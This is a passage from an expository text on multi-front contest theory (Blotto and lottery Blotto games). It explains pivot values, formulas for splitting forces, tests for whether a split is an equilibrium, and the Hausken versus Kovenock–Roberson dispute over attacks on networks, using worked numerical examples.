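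Under majority rule with an odd number of fronts, a front decides the contest only if the two sides split the other fronts equally. If each side has an even chance on every front, the probability of this split (the pivot value) is 0.5 with 3 fronts, 0.246 with 11 and 0.080 with 101. The pivot value falls much faster as fronts are added if the contest is uneven. If one side wins each front with probability 0.8, the pivot value is 0.32 with 3 fronts and 0.026 with 11.

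Other ways of dividing the prize can change this pattern. The next table compares three rules that Kuang and Lu discuss, using four fronts. Its last two columns give the pivot value of a front when one side wins each front with probability 0.5 or 0.8.

| Rule | Share for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 wins | Pivot value at 0.5 | Pivot value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
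| Majority, equal score split | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.375 | 0.240 |
| Equal split unless one side wins all | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.125 | 0.260 |

In an even contest, a front matters most under majority rule, because close scores are likely. When one side is much stronger, it often wins three fronts, and the fourth then decides whether it wins them all. So the rule that draws out the most effort depends on how evenly matched the sides are.

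### What independence leaves out

Most of these calculations assume that once both sides have committed their forces, the results on different fronts are statistically independent. This excludes chance events that affect several fronts at once, such as bad weather that slows an army everywhere, a stolen code that exposes all its plans, or a late scandal that loses a candidate votes in every state. It also excludes direct effects of one front on another, like those of the guerrilla raids on French supplies in Spain.

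Suppose the weather in the running example is equally likely to favour either side. When it favours the stronger side, that side wins the conventional front with probability 1 and the guerrilla front with probability 0.786. When it favours the weaker side, these probabilities fall to 0.6 and 0.386. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.586, but the combined results change. The table also shows the strongest positive and negative links between the fronts that those averages allow.

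| Link between the fronts | Stronger side wins both | Each side wins one | Stronger side loses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.469 | 0.449 | 0.083 |
| Shared weather | 0.509 | 0.369 | 0.123 |
| Strongest positive link | 0.586 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| Strongest negative link | 0.386 | 0.614 | 0 |

A positive link between fronts helps a side that needs both and hurts a side that needs only one. If the stronger side needs one front, its chance of success falls from 0.917 under independence to 0.877 with shared weather and 0.8 with the strongest positive link. Under a sum rule, its expected share is the same in every row. The assumption matters most when a side must hold every one of many targets. The defender who holds each of ten targets with probability 0.9 keeps them all with probability 0.349 if the targets are independent, and 0.9 if they always stand or fall together.

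Shared luck can also mislead an analyst who estimates pivot values from past results. With the shared weather and d = 1/2, the stronger side's average share is 0.818 when it wins the conventional front and 0.193 when it loses that front. The difference is 0.625, but the pivot value is 0.5. The extra 0.125 arises because the weather that helps the stronger side on the conventional front also helps it on the guerrilla front.

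Results on different fronts can be correlated even when luck is independent on each. If a side splits its force at random, a larger force on one front leaves less for the other, so a win on the first often comes with a loss on the second. The usual independence assumption allows for this because it applies only once both sides' splits are fixed. The analyst should therefore calculate the overall result for each pair of splits and then average those results, because multiplying the average chances on the two fronts would give the wrong answer.

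## Finding the split of forces under a fixed budget

A side with a fixed budget only has to decide how to divide it among the fronts. If an extra soldier would add more to its expected payoff on one front than on another, the side gains by moving soldiers from the second front to the first. At its best split, therefore, the last soldier adds the same amount on every front where the side has forces. This condition gives a formula for the split, but that split is only a candidate for an equilibrium, because the condition rules out gains from small changes but not from large ones.

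### The gain from one more unit

Suppose a side commits x to a front, its opponent commits y, and the side wins with probability p. Under the ratio function, its odds of winning are (x/y)^γ, so 1% more force raises the odds by about γ%. Since a 1% rise in the odds raises p by about p(1 − p) percentage points, 1% more force raises p by about γ·p(1 − p) percentage points.

In the running example, when both sides use the same split, the stronger side wins the conventional front (γ = 2) with probability 0.8 and the guerrilla front (γ = 0.5) with probability 0.586. An extra 1% of force raises its chance of winning by 0.32 percentage points on the conventional front, but by only 0.12 points on the guerrilla front. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the front is even and shrinks towards zero as one side becomes certain to win.

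One per cent of a large force is more soldiers than one per cent of a small one, so the gain per unit is γ·p(1 − p)/x. Multiplying by the pivot value V of the front turns a better chance on the front into a better overall result:

marginal gain = γ · p(1 − p) · V / x

Now take two fronts, a and b, which the stronger side wins with probabilities p and q. Setting the marginal gains equal and rearranging gives

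xa / xb = [γa · p(1 − p) · Va] / [γb · q(1 − q) · Vb]

With more than two fronts, each front receives force in proportion to its own γ·p(1 − p)·V.

### Why both sides choose the same split

The opponent's chance of winning front a is 1 − p, so p(1 − p) is the same in its condition. When the sides compete for a fixed total prize, the pivot values are also the same for both. The right-hand side of the formula is therefore the same for both sides, so they split their forces in the same way.

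If both sides use the same split, the ratio of weaker to stronger force on every front is simply r. The stronger side's chances are then

p = 1/(1 + r^γa) and q = 1/(1 + r^γb)

Neither expression contains the combination rule. The rule affects where the sides send their forces and what the front results are worth, but not the odds on any front, as long as a pure equilibrium exists. An analyst can therefore work out p and q from r, use them to find the pivot values, and put everything into the formula. Anyone who only wants the expected overall result doesn't need to find the split.

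The weaker side doesn't favour the guerrilla front, even though it wins there 41% of the time, compared with 20% on the conventional front. The best split depends on how much extra force would improve its chance of winning on each front, and 1% more force adds over twice as much to that chance on the conventional front as on the guerrilla front.

De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues derive the same condition for their version of the contest, in which a draw restores each side's resources. They also show that both sides must fight on both fronts in any pure equilibrium. If one side leaves the conventional front empty, its opponent wants to capture that front with the smallest possible force, but there is no smallest positive amount. If one side leaves the guerrilla front empty while its opponent defends it, that side would do better to send some force there, because when γ is below 1 the very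 first units raise the chance of winning extremely fast. The same reasoning works for the other draw values in the running example, so under each rule the candidate pair of splits is the only possible pure equilibrium.

### The running example under four rules

The table applies the formula to the running example, where r = 0.5, for four draw values (d). The splits are calculated, not taken from a published table, and all four are candidates that still need testing.

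| Rule | Pivot value, conventional | Pivot value, guerrilla | Share sent to conventional front | Stronger side's expected share of prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger side must win both (d = 0) | 0.586 | 0.800 | 0.659 | 0.469 |
| Sum rule, equal fronts (d = 1/2) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.725 | 0.693 |
| Draw restores resources (d = 2/3) | 0.471 | 0.400 | 0.757 | 0.768 |
| Stronger side needs only one (d = 1) | 0.414 | 0.200 | 0.845 | 0.917 |

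Under the sum rule the pivot values cancel, so the ratio of conventional to guerrilla forces is 0.32 to 0.121, or 2.64 to 1. Each side therefore puts 72.5% of its budget on the conventional front. As a check, the stronger side's marginal gain is 0.5 × 0.32/0.725 on the conventional front and 0.5 × 0.121/0.275 on the guerrilla front, and both equal 0.221. The weaker side has half as much force as the stronger side on each front, so its marginal gains both equal 0.441, and an extra unit of force adds twice as much to its gain.

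The other rules change the split of forces because they change the pivot values. When the stronger side must win both fronts, the guerrilla front has the higher pivot value, and both sides send more forces there than under the sum rule.

When the stronger side needs to win only one front, the conventional front has the higher pivot value, so both sides move troops there instead. A draw that restores resources leaves the stronger side with two thirds of the prize, so it falls between this case and the sum rule.

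The weaker side follows the same shifts even though its task is the reverse of its opponent's. In the top row it needs only one front, so it might do better by abandoning the conventional front and sending everything to the guerrilla front. The marginal condition doesn't cover a move that large, and the 0.659 candidate fails because of this move.

If one front decides the whole contest, as in the earlier weighted-threshold example, the other front has a pivot value of zero and gets no forces under the formula.

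Small errors in the split usually make little difference to the result. Suppose the sum rule applies and the weaker side uses the candidate split of 0.725. If the stronger side mistakenly uses 0.659, its expected share falls from 0.693 to 0.690. With an even split, its share falls to 0.656. The third decimal place of a recommended split therefore has little practical importance, especially as γ is rarely known with any precision.

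### How the split depends on the resource ratio

With equal budgets, p and q are both one half. The pivot value of each front is then d + ½(1 − 2d), which equals one half whatever d is. Everything cancels except the technology parameters, and the share sent to front a is

γa / (γa + γb)

In the running example this is 2/2.5, or 0.8. When the sides are equally strong, all four rules give the same split. If the fronts differ in value, those values still affect the split. With a sum rule and fronts worth 0.6 and 0.4, the conventional front would receive 0.857 of the budget.

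The rules begin to matter a great deal as the weaker side's budget shrinks. The next table gives the candidate share for the conventional front, again with γ = 2 and γ = 0.5.

| Resource ratio r | Stronger side must win both | Sum rule | Draw restores resources | Stronger side needs one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.75 | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.793 | 0.827 |
| 0.5 | 0.659 | 0.725 | 0.757 | 0.845 |
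| 0.25 | 0.414 | 0.499 | 0.629 | 0.850 |
| 0.1 | 0.142 | 0.177 | 0.384 | 0.839 |

Under the sum rule, the conventional front gets fewer troops because its result becomes almost certain. When r is 0.1, the stronger side wins there 99% of the time, so neither side can change much by reinforcing it. The result on the guerrilla front is still in doubt, with the stronger side winning 76% of the time.

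The last column hardly changes because the formula simplifies to γa·p/(γb·q) when the stronger side needs only one front. Both p and q lie between one half and one, so p/q stays between one half and two. When the stronger side must win both fronts, the formula becomes γa(1 − p)/(γb(1 − q)). Each front then receives force in proportion to γ times the risk that the stronger side loses it, and on the conventional front that risk almost disappears.

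The formula gives a number for every resource ratio, even those at which the contest has no pure equilibrium. For example, at r = 0.1 under the sum rule, the weaker side would do slightly better by sending everything to the guerrilla front.

### Fronts that differ in value

The oldest result of this kind comes from advertising. Friedman (1958), in *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures*, studied how companies should divide advertising budgets among areas and media. In the model that later writers took up, two firms with fixed budgets compete on lottery fronts under a sum rule. In Kovenock and Roberson's modern statement of the result, each side divides its budget in proportion to the values of the fronts, and its expected share of the total value equals its share of the combined budgets.

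On lottery fronts γ is 1 everywhere, so p is the same on every front and the formula splits each budget in proportion to the fronts' values. If three towns are worth 5, 3 and 2, a firm with a budget of 1 spends 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a rival with a budget of 0.5 spends 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. The first firm wins each town with probability two thirds, so it expects to win 6.67 of the 10 at stake.

Large departures from Friedman's split also lower a firm's expected winnings. If the smaller firm abandons the town worth 2 and moves its 0.1 to the town worth 5, its chance there rises from 0.333 to 0.412, but its expected winnings fall from 3.33 to 3.06. Because each extra unit in a town adds less than the one before, a firm that concentrates its spending always loses more elsewhere than it gains. In *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games*, Duffy and Matros (2015) extend the result to any number of sides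 and show that the equilibrium is unique.

Kovenock and Roberson show that even when sides can save resources, they still divide what they spend in proportion to front values, but they may spend less in total. Suppose budgets are 1 and 0.5 and the fronts are worth 2.5 altogether, in the same units as the resources. The weaker side spends all of its 0.5, while the stronger side spends only 0.618 and saves the rest. The stronger side's chance of winning each front is then 0.553, rather than the 0.667 it would have if both sides spent their full budgets.

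Robson (2005), in *Multi-Item Contests*, generalised Friedman's model to fronts that differ in value, in γ and in any built-in advantage for one side. The advantage multiplies that side's term in the ratio function, like the constant for defenders described earlier. In Robson's solution, both sides split their forces in the same way, giving each front a share proportional to its value times γ·p(1 − p). This is the general formula under a sum rule, which Robson derives for values of γ up to 1.

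An advantage on one front can lead both parties, including the favoured one, to spend less there because the front is no longer close. Suppose two parties with equal budgets contest three equally valuable districts, all lottery fronts, and one party's spending counts four times as much in one of them. That party wins the district with probability 0.8. Both parties spend 24% of their budgets there and 38% in each of the others, compared with a third in each if there were no advantage. Robson shows more generally that a front attracts the most force when its built-in advantage exactly offsets the difference in budgets, making the fight even.

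The effect of changing γ is harder to predict. Robson finds that when budgets are equal, a higher γ on one front always draws more force to it. When budgets are unequal, it can draw more force or less, because a higher γ makes force count for more but also makes the front more one-sided. If neither side has a built-in advantage on a front, the formula gives that front the most force when the stronger side's probability of winning there is about 0.82. At r = 0.5, this corresponds to a γ of about 2.2. In the running example, raising γ on the conventional front from 2 to 5 would therefore reduce its share under the sum rule from 0.725 to 0.548, although the second figure is again only a candidate.

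### Fronts that both sides leave empty

Real campaigns often ignore some districts, but this never happens in these models as long as every front has some value. Robson attributes this to how the ratio function behaves when forces are very small. When γ is below 1 and the opponent has forces on a front, the first units sent there bring an extremely large gain per unit, so leaving the front empty is always a mistake. On a lottery front the gain per unit is limited, and a side may do best to stay away from a heavily defended one. But its opponent could then hold that front with the smallest possible force, so the two plans would not be an equilibrium.

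Robson therefore adds a fixed amount to each side's force on every front, such as the support that a party has in a district before it spends anything. In one example, two sides with equal budgets R compete on two lottery fronts, and on each front both sides start with the same amount of free support. They both send everything to the second front if

V2/(R + β2) ≥ V1/β1

where V1 and V2 are the values of the fronts and β1 and β2 are the free amounts. With a budget of 1 and free support of 0.5 on each front, both sides ignore the first front if the second is at least three times as valuable. With free support of only 0.1, the second front has to be eleven times as valuable.

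Near these thresholds, the plain formula can give the wrong split. If one front is worth a quarter as much as the other, the formula always assigns it a fifth of the budget, but with free support of 0.5 that front receives nothing. Neither side changes its plan until the front's value rises enough, and then both start spending there at once.

### Majority rule with weighted fronts

When a side wins the whole contest by taking fronts worth more than half of the total value, the fronts' values no longer directly determine how forces are split. Duffy and Matros study this rule for lottery fronts and fixed budgets, with American presidential elections in mind. They show that if a pure equilibrium exists, both sides divide their forces according to how often each front is pivotal.

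M. Lake found in 1979 that, for equal budgets, the split matches the Banzhaf power index, a measure from the study of voting. Each front's index is the number of winning combinations that would become losing ones without it, divided by the sum of these numbers for all fronts.

Duffy and Matros give an example with one front worth 3 points and four fronts worth 1 each. A side needs at least 4 of the 7 points to win. The large front is pivotal in 14 winning combinations and each small front in only 2. With equal budgets, both sides therefore send 14/22, or 63.6%, of their forces to the large front. Under a sum rule, they would send 42.9%, which is the large front's share of the total value.

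Unequal budgets change this slightly, because some combinations become more likely than others. If the budgets are 1 and 0.5, the stronger side wins each front with probability two thirds. The pivot value is then 64/81 for the large front and 10/81 for each small one, so the large front's share falls to 61.5%. The Banzhaf index treats all combinations as equally likely, so it does not capture this difference. With four or fewer fronts, it still gives the right proportions if no combination of fronts holds exactly half the value.

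Duffy and Matros prove that with three fronts, the split is an equilibrium if the weaker side's budget is at least a third of the stronger side's. With four fronts, their proof covers every set of values only if the weaker side's budget is at least 9/11 (about 82%) of the stronger side's. These conditions are sufficient, but a pure equilibrium may also exist when they are not met.

### When the two sides value fronts differently

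The equal-split result depends on both sides having the same relative pivot values. Two firms may disagree about which market is more valuable, for example because one firm already has a factory in one of them.

Suppose two sides have budgets of 1 each and compete on two lottery fronts under a sum rule. One values the fronts at 2 and 1, and the other values them at 1 and 2. Each side equates its marginal gains by sending two thirds of its force to the front it prefers. It wins that front with probability two thirds and expects a total value of 1.67, compared with 1.5 under matching splits. Both sides can gain because their different valuations mean the contest is no longer constant-sum.

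*A lottery Blotto game with heterogeneous items of asymmetric valuations* (2018) proves that contests of this type have an equilibrium for any finite number of sides and describes all the equilibria for two sides. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) notes that the earlier paper includes an example with several pure equilibria, so an analyst who finds one equilibrium in such a contest can't assume that the sides will play it.

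Fronts can also complement each other. An army may gain little from controlling the air if it loses on the ground, and a social media platform needs both users and advertisers. Stephenson (2024), in *Multi-battle contests over complementary battlefields*, models such cases by treating the success function as the share of each front's prize that a side wins. The side's payoff depends on a kind of average that gives great weight to its smallest shares. In one version with two equally valuable fronts, winning 90% of one prize and 10% of the other is worth only as much as winning 18% of both.

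For complementary fronts, Stephenson finds exactly one pure equilibrium. If γ is the same on every front, each side divides its budget in proportion to front values, however high γ is. Under a sum rule, the general formula gives the same split as a candidate equilibrium, since a common γ cancels. But when γ is high enough, a side gains by giving up one front to concentrate on another, and only mixed equilibria remain. With complementary fronts, giving up a front reduces the payoff to zero, so neither side gains by it.

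Stephenson's result doesn't extend directly to the running example. If γ differs between complementary fronts and the budgets are unequal, the two sides' marginal conditions no longer lead to the same split.

### Exact and approximate solutions when γ varies

For sum rules, *Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game* proves that a pure equilibrium always exists, for any budgets and front values, if γ is at most 1 on every front. It also gives examples where γ exceeds 1 on only one front and no pure equilibrium exists. The running example has one front with γ above 1, so no general theorem of this kind guarantees that its candidates work.

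According to *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (Vu, Loiseau and Silva, 2019), Osório computed approximate solutions in 2013 for a slightly more general success function, but found no convenient formula for cases where the sides value fronts differently. *Resource-Splitting Games with Tullock-Based Lossy Contests* (2025) describes a four-step procedure for calculating the equilibrium of a related Blotto game in which taking part also has a cost proportional to the resources used.

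Vu and colleagues look for approximate equilibria, pairs of plans where neither side can gain more than a small, known amount by switching to another plan. Their plans are randomized and quick to compute, even with very many fronts. The plans allow values to differ between fronts and between sides, and they work with either the ratio or the difference function. The plans come from the auction version of the contest, so they work well only when the larger force nearly always wins.

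The guaranteed error shrinks only if the number of fronts grows and γ grows faster still. Ignoring logarithmic terms, halving it takes about four times as many fronts and a γ about eight times as high. The result might suit an online advertising contest over thousands of users in which the higher bidder nearly always wins. It offers no useful guarantee for two fronts with γ at 2 and 0.5.

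## Checking whether the split is an equilibrium

The marginal conditions rule out gains from small changes, but a side may still gain from a large one, such as giving up one front and sending everything to another. A split that meets these conditions may therefore be a local maximum of that side's payoff but not the global maximum.

If each extra unit of force adds less to a side's overall payoff than the one before, the payoff has only one peak and the marginal conditions are enough. A front with γ above 1 can create a second peak, because small forces achieve very little there. The combination rule can also create one. Fan and colleagues point out that when sides choose how much to spend, the return to extra effort can rise near a prize threshold before it falls.

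### How to test a candidate

An analyst can test a candidate split by holding the opponent's plan fixed and calculating what a side would get from other plans. The extreme plans are a sensible place to start. If the budget is fixed, these put everything on one front or, when there are more than two fronts, on each smaller group of fronts. If the side chooses how much to spend, it can also give up some fronts and save the money, or stay out altogether. The analyst then does the same for the other side.

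One profitable alternative is enough to reject the candidate split. If the extreme splits bring no gain, the analyst still has to try those in between. For two fronts and fixed budgets, testing a hundred possible splits in a spreadsheet usually suffices.

The check is easier when all fronts are identical and γ is at most 1. Fan and colleagues prove that an even split is then the best reply to an opponent with the same positive force on every front. Suppose the opponent has 0.25 on each of two lottery fronts. A side that sends 0.4 and 0.1 wins both with probability 0.176 and loses both with probability 0.275. If it sends 0.25 to each, both probabilities are 0.25. The even split makes two wins more likely and two losses less likely, so it is better under any rule that rewards extra wins.

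When the sides choose how much to spend, only the total remains to be checked. Kuang and Lu give an exact test for rules that treat both sides alike. It uses a graph of a side's expected share of the prize against the ratio of its spending to its rival's, with a tangent drawn at the candidate. If the curve rises above the tangent at any point, the side can gain by moving there, because its costs rise linearly with its spending. The candidate is an equilibrium exactly when neither side's curve rises above its tangent at any level of spending, including zero.

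### Why the running example has no pure equilibrium when the stronger side must win both fronts

In the running example, the stronger side has a budget of 1 and the weaker side has 0.5. If the stronger side must win both fronts, the candidate split allocates 65.9% of each budget to the conventional front. The table shows what happens if the stronger side keeps to this split and the weaker side tries others.

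| Weaker side's share on conventional front | Wins conventional front | Wins guerrilla front | Wins at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.535 | 0.537 |
| 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.484 | 0.527 |
| 0.659 (candidate) | 0.200 | 0.414 | 0.531 |
| 0.8 | 0.269 | 0.351 | 0.526 |
| 1 | 0.365 | 0 | 0.365 |

A small move away from the candidate split in either direction lowers the weaker side's chance of success. But if the weaker side keeps moving troops to the guerrilla front, its chance eventually rises again, reaching 0.548 when it has no troops left on the conventional front. With γ = 2, a tenth of its budget wins the conventional front only 6 times in 1,000, so those troops are more useful on the guerrilla front.

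The candidate was the only possible pure equilibrium, so there is none. Following the two sides' replies shows why they never settle:

1. The weaker side sends everything to the guerrilla front.
2. The stronger side now needs only a token force on the conventional front. If it leaves 0.01 there and moves the rest, it wins both fronts with probability 0.585.
3. The weaker side sends 0.05 to the conventional front, where it now outnumbers its opponent five to one. Its chance of winning at least one front jumps to 0.977.
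4. The stronger side reinforces the conventional front, and the weaker side again has a reason to leave it.

The sides therefore have to randomise.

Only the one-enough side can upset a candidate in this way. The all-needed side's chance of success is the product of its chances on the fronts. If it has x units of force on a front and wins there with probability p, 1% more force there raises that product by about γ(1 − p)%. The proportional gain per unit is γ(1 − p)/x, which falls as x grows for any γ. A split that meets the marginal conditions is therefore this side's best.

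For the side that needs only one front, 1% more force on a front cuts the chance of losing the whole contest by about γp%, so each extra unit of force cuts it by a fraction of about γp/x. This return per unit rises at first if γ is above 1, because p initially grows faster than x, but always falls if γ is at most 1. So with fixed budgets and independent fronts, the candidate split is always an equilibrium if no front has γ above 1.

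For each of the four rules, the next table compares each side's expected share of the prize at the candidate split with its expected share if it switches to the better of its concentrated plans.

| Rule | Weaker side, candidate | Weaker side, all on guerrilla | Stronger side, candidate | Stronger side, all on conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger side must win both | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.469 | 0 |
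| Sum rule, equal fronts | 0.307 | 0.287 | 0.693 | 0.442 |
| Draw restores resources | 0.232 | 0.196 | 0.768 | 0.583 |
| Stronger side needs only one | 0.083 | 0 | 0.917 | 0.848 |

Only the first candidate fails. Checking the splits in between shows no profitable change under the other three rules, so those candidates are equilibria.

Whether the candidate split is an equilibrium also depends on the resource ratio r. When the stronger side must win both fronts, the split is not an equilibrium if r is below about 0.62. Under the sum rule, the threshold is about 0.39. The candidate splits calculated earlier for r = 0.25 and r = 0.1 are therefore not equilibria under either rule.

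### When a side can stay out

When sides choose how much to spend, each can guarantee itself a payoff of at least zero by spending nothing, so no equilibrium can give it less. Suppose two equal sides compete on one front for a prize worth 1. Under the marginal condition, each spends γ/4 and wins half the time. At γ = 3, each would spend 0.75 for an expected prize of 0.5, so each would do better to spend nothing. Under the ratio function, both sides spending nothing isn't an equilibrium either. A pure equilibrium exists in this example only if γ is at most 2.

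This check led to a dispute about attacks on networks. In *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, Hausken (2007; journal publication 2008) modelled a system of several components, such as a computer network or a supply chain. In the basic version, the defender must keep every component working, and the attacker needs to disable only one. Each component has its own γ, and the two sides may have different costs and stakes (the values they place on success).

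Hausken solved the marginal conditions for both sides. In that solution, the ratio of defending to attacking force on a component depends only on stakes and unit costs. If the defender's stake is twice the attacker's and their costs are equal, the defender has twice as much force everywhere. Both sides also spend the same fraction of their own stake on each component:

γ × (attacker's chance of winning the component) × H

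Here H is the chance that the whole system holds. Let S be the sum, over all components, of γ times the attacker's chance. Each side then spends a fraction S × H of its stake in total, and the payoffs are

defender: stake × H(1 − S)

attacker: stake × [1 − H(1 + S)]

Either payoff can be negative. In one of Hausken's examples, two components both have γ = 2, the stakes are equal and attacking costs twice as much as defending. The defender holds each component 80% of the time and the whole system 64% of the time. Each side spends 51.2% of its stake, so the defender gains 12.8% of its stake, while the attacker, who succeeds 36% of the time, loses 15.2%.

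Hausken called the outcome in such cases a "corner solution". The attacker withdraws and gets zero, while the defender spends almost nothing and keeps the full value of the system.

### Kovenock and Roberson's objection

Kovenock and Roberson (2012) objected to this in a comment with the same title as Hausken's paper. If a side would do better by doing nothing, the solution is not an equilibrium, and the corner solution is not one either. Suppose the defender in Hausken's example leaves a force of 0.001 on each component, with the stake set to 1. The attacker can send 0.01 to one component at a cost of 0.02 and win with probability 0.99, so it would do better to attack than to stay out.

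Kovenock and Roberson turned the objection into two conditions that any pure equilibrium of the model must meet. In the notation above, they are

S ≤ 1 and H(1 + S) ≤ 1

The first condition keeps the defender's payoff from being negative, and the second does the same for the attacker. Hausken's example meets the first condition, since S is 0.8, but fails the second, since 0.64 × 1.8 is 1.152.

When stakes and costs are equal, the attacker wins each component half the time. S is then half the sum of the γ values, so the first condition requires that sum to be at most 2. The limit on γ for a single front therefore applies to the total across the whole system. Ten components with γ = 0.3 each exceed this limit because their total is 3.

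The running example's fronts, with γ = 2 and γ = 0.5, also exceed it. With equal stakes of 1, the defender would spend 0.25 on the first front and 0.0625 on the second. It would have only a 0.25 chance of holding both, so it would lose 0.0625 on average.

The objection applies to more than one paper, because many later studies of attacked networks built on Hausken's solution. Kovenock and Roberson criticise several of them for assuming that both sides spread their forces evenly over identical components and not checking that a pure equilibrium exists.

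### Hausken's replies

Hausken (2010) answered an early version of the comment and denied any technical error. Hausken argued that the two conditions were not new, because the original paper had already separated the cases with negative payoffs. The paper had also never used the word "equilibrium". Hausken accepted that the corner solution was not a Nash equilibrium, but defended it as one of many possible assumptions about what players do when no pure equilibrium exists. Hausken also dismissed the claim that the conditions were restrictive as "armchair reasoning", since nobody had measured which parameter values were realistic.

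In a rejoinder, Kovenock and Roberson (2012) called most of these points "either tangential or irrelevant" and said that the reply showed continuing misunderstandings. Hausken (2012) then agreed that the original paper had given only necessary conditions for an equilibrium and that "corner assumption" would have been a better term, but maintained that the critique merely repeated what the paper contained.

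Kovenock and Roberson were right on the main point. Hausken's formulas solve the marginal conditions correctly, and the original paper noted that payoffs could be negative. But one of its propositions states that the system is completely secure when the attacker's calculated payoff is negative and the defender's is positive, and completely insecure when the signs are reversed. Neither conclusion follows, because the side that has supposedly withdrawn would gain by returning. Hausken was right that judging how often this matters in practice requires evidence about γ, stakes and costs.

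The first reply also claimed that the solution is a Nash equilibrium whenever both payoffs are positive. Kovenock and Roberson left open whether their conditions are sufficient in general, but the running example's two fronts show that they are not. Suppose the defender's stake is 1.6, the attacker's is 1 and costs are equal. Then S is 0.783 and H is 0.402, so both conditions hold. The attacker succeeds with probability 0.598 and spends 0.314, for a payoff of 0.284. If it drops its attack on the conventional front, its probability of success falls to 0.442 and its spending to 0.089, so its payoff rises to 0.353.

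A simple rule detects this problem. Let p be the defender's chance of holding a component. If the attacker drops that component, it gives up H(1 − p)/p in chance of success and saves γ(1 − p)H in spending, so it gains whenever γ × p is above 1. On the conventional front, γ × p is 2 × 0.719, or 1.44. If γ is at most 1, the attacker never gains by dropping a single component.

Hausken's last reply added conditions on how returns change. For γ above 1, they in effect require each side's chance on each component to exceed (γ − 1)/(2γ), the point where returns start to diminish. The example meets these conditions too, since the attacker's chance on the conventional front is 0.281 and the threshold is 0.25. The conditions rule out gains from small changes on one component, but not from a large change such as dropping a component.

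### Attack and defence on lottery fronts

The case where every target is a lottery front has a complete answer. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs only one. With equal unit costs, as Kovenock and Roberson report the result, a pure equilibrium exists only if

defender's stake ≥ (n − 1) × attacker's stake

where n is the number of targets. The condition follows from S ≤ 1. On a lottery front, the attacker's chance is its stake divided by the sum of the two stakes, and n times that chance must not exceed 1. The attacker's own condition always holds on lottery fronts.

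Suppose there are three targets, the defender's stake is 3 and the attacker's is 1. The defender's stake is above the minimum of 2, so the test is met. The attacker wins each target with probability 0.25, and the system holds with probability 0.75³, or 0.422. The defender spends 0.25 × 0.422 × 3 = 0.316 on each target, and the attacker spends 0.105. After subtracting spending on all three targets, the defender's expected payoff is 0.316 and the attacker's is 0.262.

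The attacker can't do better by concentrating on one target. If it puts its whole 0.316 there, it matches the defender and succeeds with probability 0.5, compared with 0.578 at the candidate. Its best attack on a single target uses 0.246 and yields a payoff of 0.191.

Extra targets quickly eliminate the defender's gain. With the same stakes, the defender expects 0.844 from a system with two targets, 0.316 with three and nothing with four. With more than four, the marginal conditions would give it a negative payoff. Clark and Konrad find that enough fronts outweigh even a defensive advantage at every front. If each defending unit counts as two attacking units, the condition becomes 2 × defender's stake ≥ (n − 1) × attacker's stake. With equal stakes, this raises the largest number of targets from two to three. Beyond the limit, the defender sometimes surrenders without a fight.

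Lower values of γ usually make a pure equilibrium easier to sustain. When targets are identical, γ is at most 1 and costs don't vary between targets, Kovenock and Roberson say that their two conditions are necessary and sufficient for a pure equilibrium. The table shows the smallest ratio of the defender's stake to the attacker's that meets these conditions when both sides have the same costs.

| Targets | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
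|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | any | 1 |
| 3 | any | 0.25 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 10 | 5.06 | 16 | 9 |

With ten targets, the requirement is higher at γ = 0.5 than at γ = 1. A lower γ reduces what both sides spend at given odds, but it also makes the defender's larger stake less useful. At γ = 0.5, a stake nine times the attacker's gives the defender odds of only 3 to 1 on each target.

The table contains "any" where γ is at most 1/n. Fan and colleagues prove that in this range there is exactly one equilibrium, which is pure, however much the two sides' costs differ. Their result covers any rule that splits a fixed prize according to the number of fronts won and never penalises an extra win, including rules that favour one side. No higher limit on γ would hold for all such rules, because above 1/n a defender who must win every front does better by staying out if its costs are high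 enough relative to the attacker's.

These limits come from the option to save resources. With fixed budgets, an even split over identical lottery fronts is an equilibrium for any number of fronts and any pair of budgets. A badly outnumbered defender will probably lose, but it gains nothing by holding troops back. An analyst who assumes a fixed defence budget can therefore find an equilibrium in a contest where a defender free to save the money would sometimes give up.

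### Fronts that complement each other

In every failure so far, a side gains by giving up a front or the whole contest. Stephenson's pure equilibrium for complementary fronts holds at any γ because a side that abandons any one of these fronts gets nothing. Fronts are complementary if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one prize makes up for less of another, is below 1.

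A sum rule gives a different result. Suppose two sides with equal budgets of 1 compete on fronts worth 2/3 and 1/3. If both split their budgets in proportion to these values, each gets half of the total. If one side instead moves its whole budget to the larger front, it has 1 there against the other side's 2/3. This raises its payoff above 1/2 when γ is above about 2.7, and to almost 2/3 when γ is very high, because it then takes nearly all of that front.

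Stephenson's result extends to the borderline case where the elasticity is exactly 1 and a side's payoff depends on the product of its shares. This matches a contest in which a side must win every front to get the prize, and nobody gets it if the fronts are split. If the fronts are independent and identical, each side maximises the product of its chances, and an even split is an equilibrium for any γ.

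In attack and defence, only the defender needs to win every front. The result doesn't apply to the attacker, who can replace success on one front with success on another. In the running example, the stronger side needs both fronts and never gains by abandoning one, but the weaker side needs only one and does better by abandoning the conventional front.

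## Randomising when no fixed split is stable

The larger force always wins an auction front, so a side that knows its opponent's split needs to send only slightly more than its opponent to win a front. Suppose two sides with fixed budgets of 1 and 0.6 fight on five auction fronts of equal value under a sum rule. If the stronger side can predict its opponent's split, it sends slightly more to every front and wins all five. If the weaker side knows that its opponent will put 0.2 on each front, it puts 0.3 on each of two fronts and wins both. No other fixed split protects the stronger side better, because its two most lightly held fronts never contain more than 0.4 in total.

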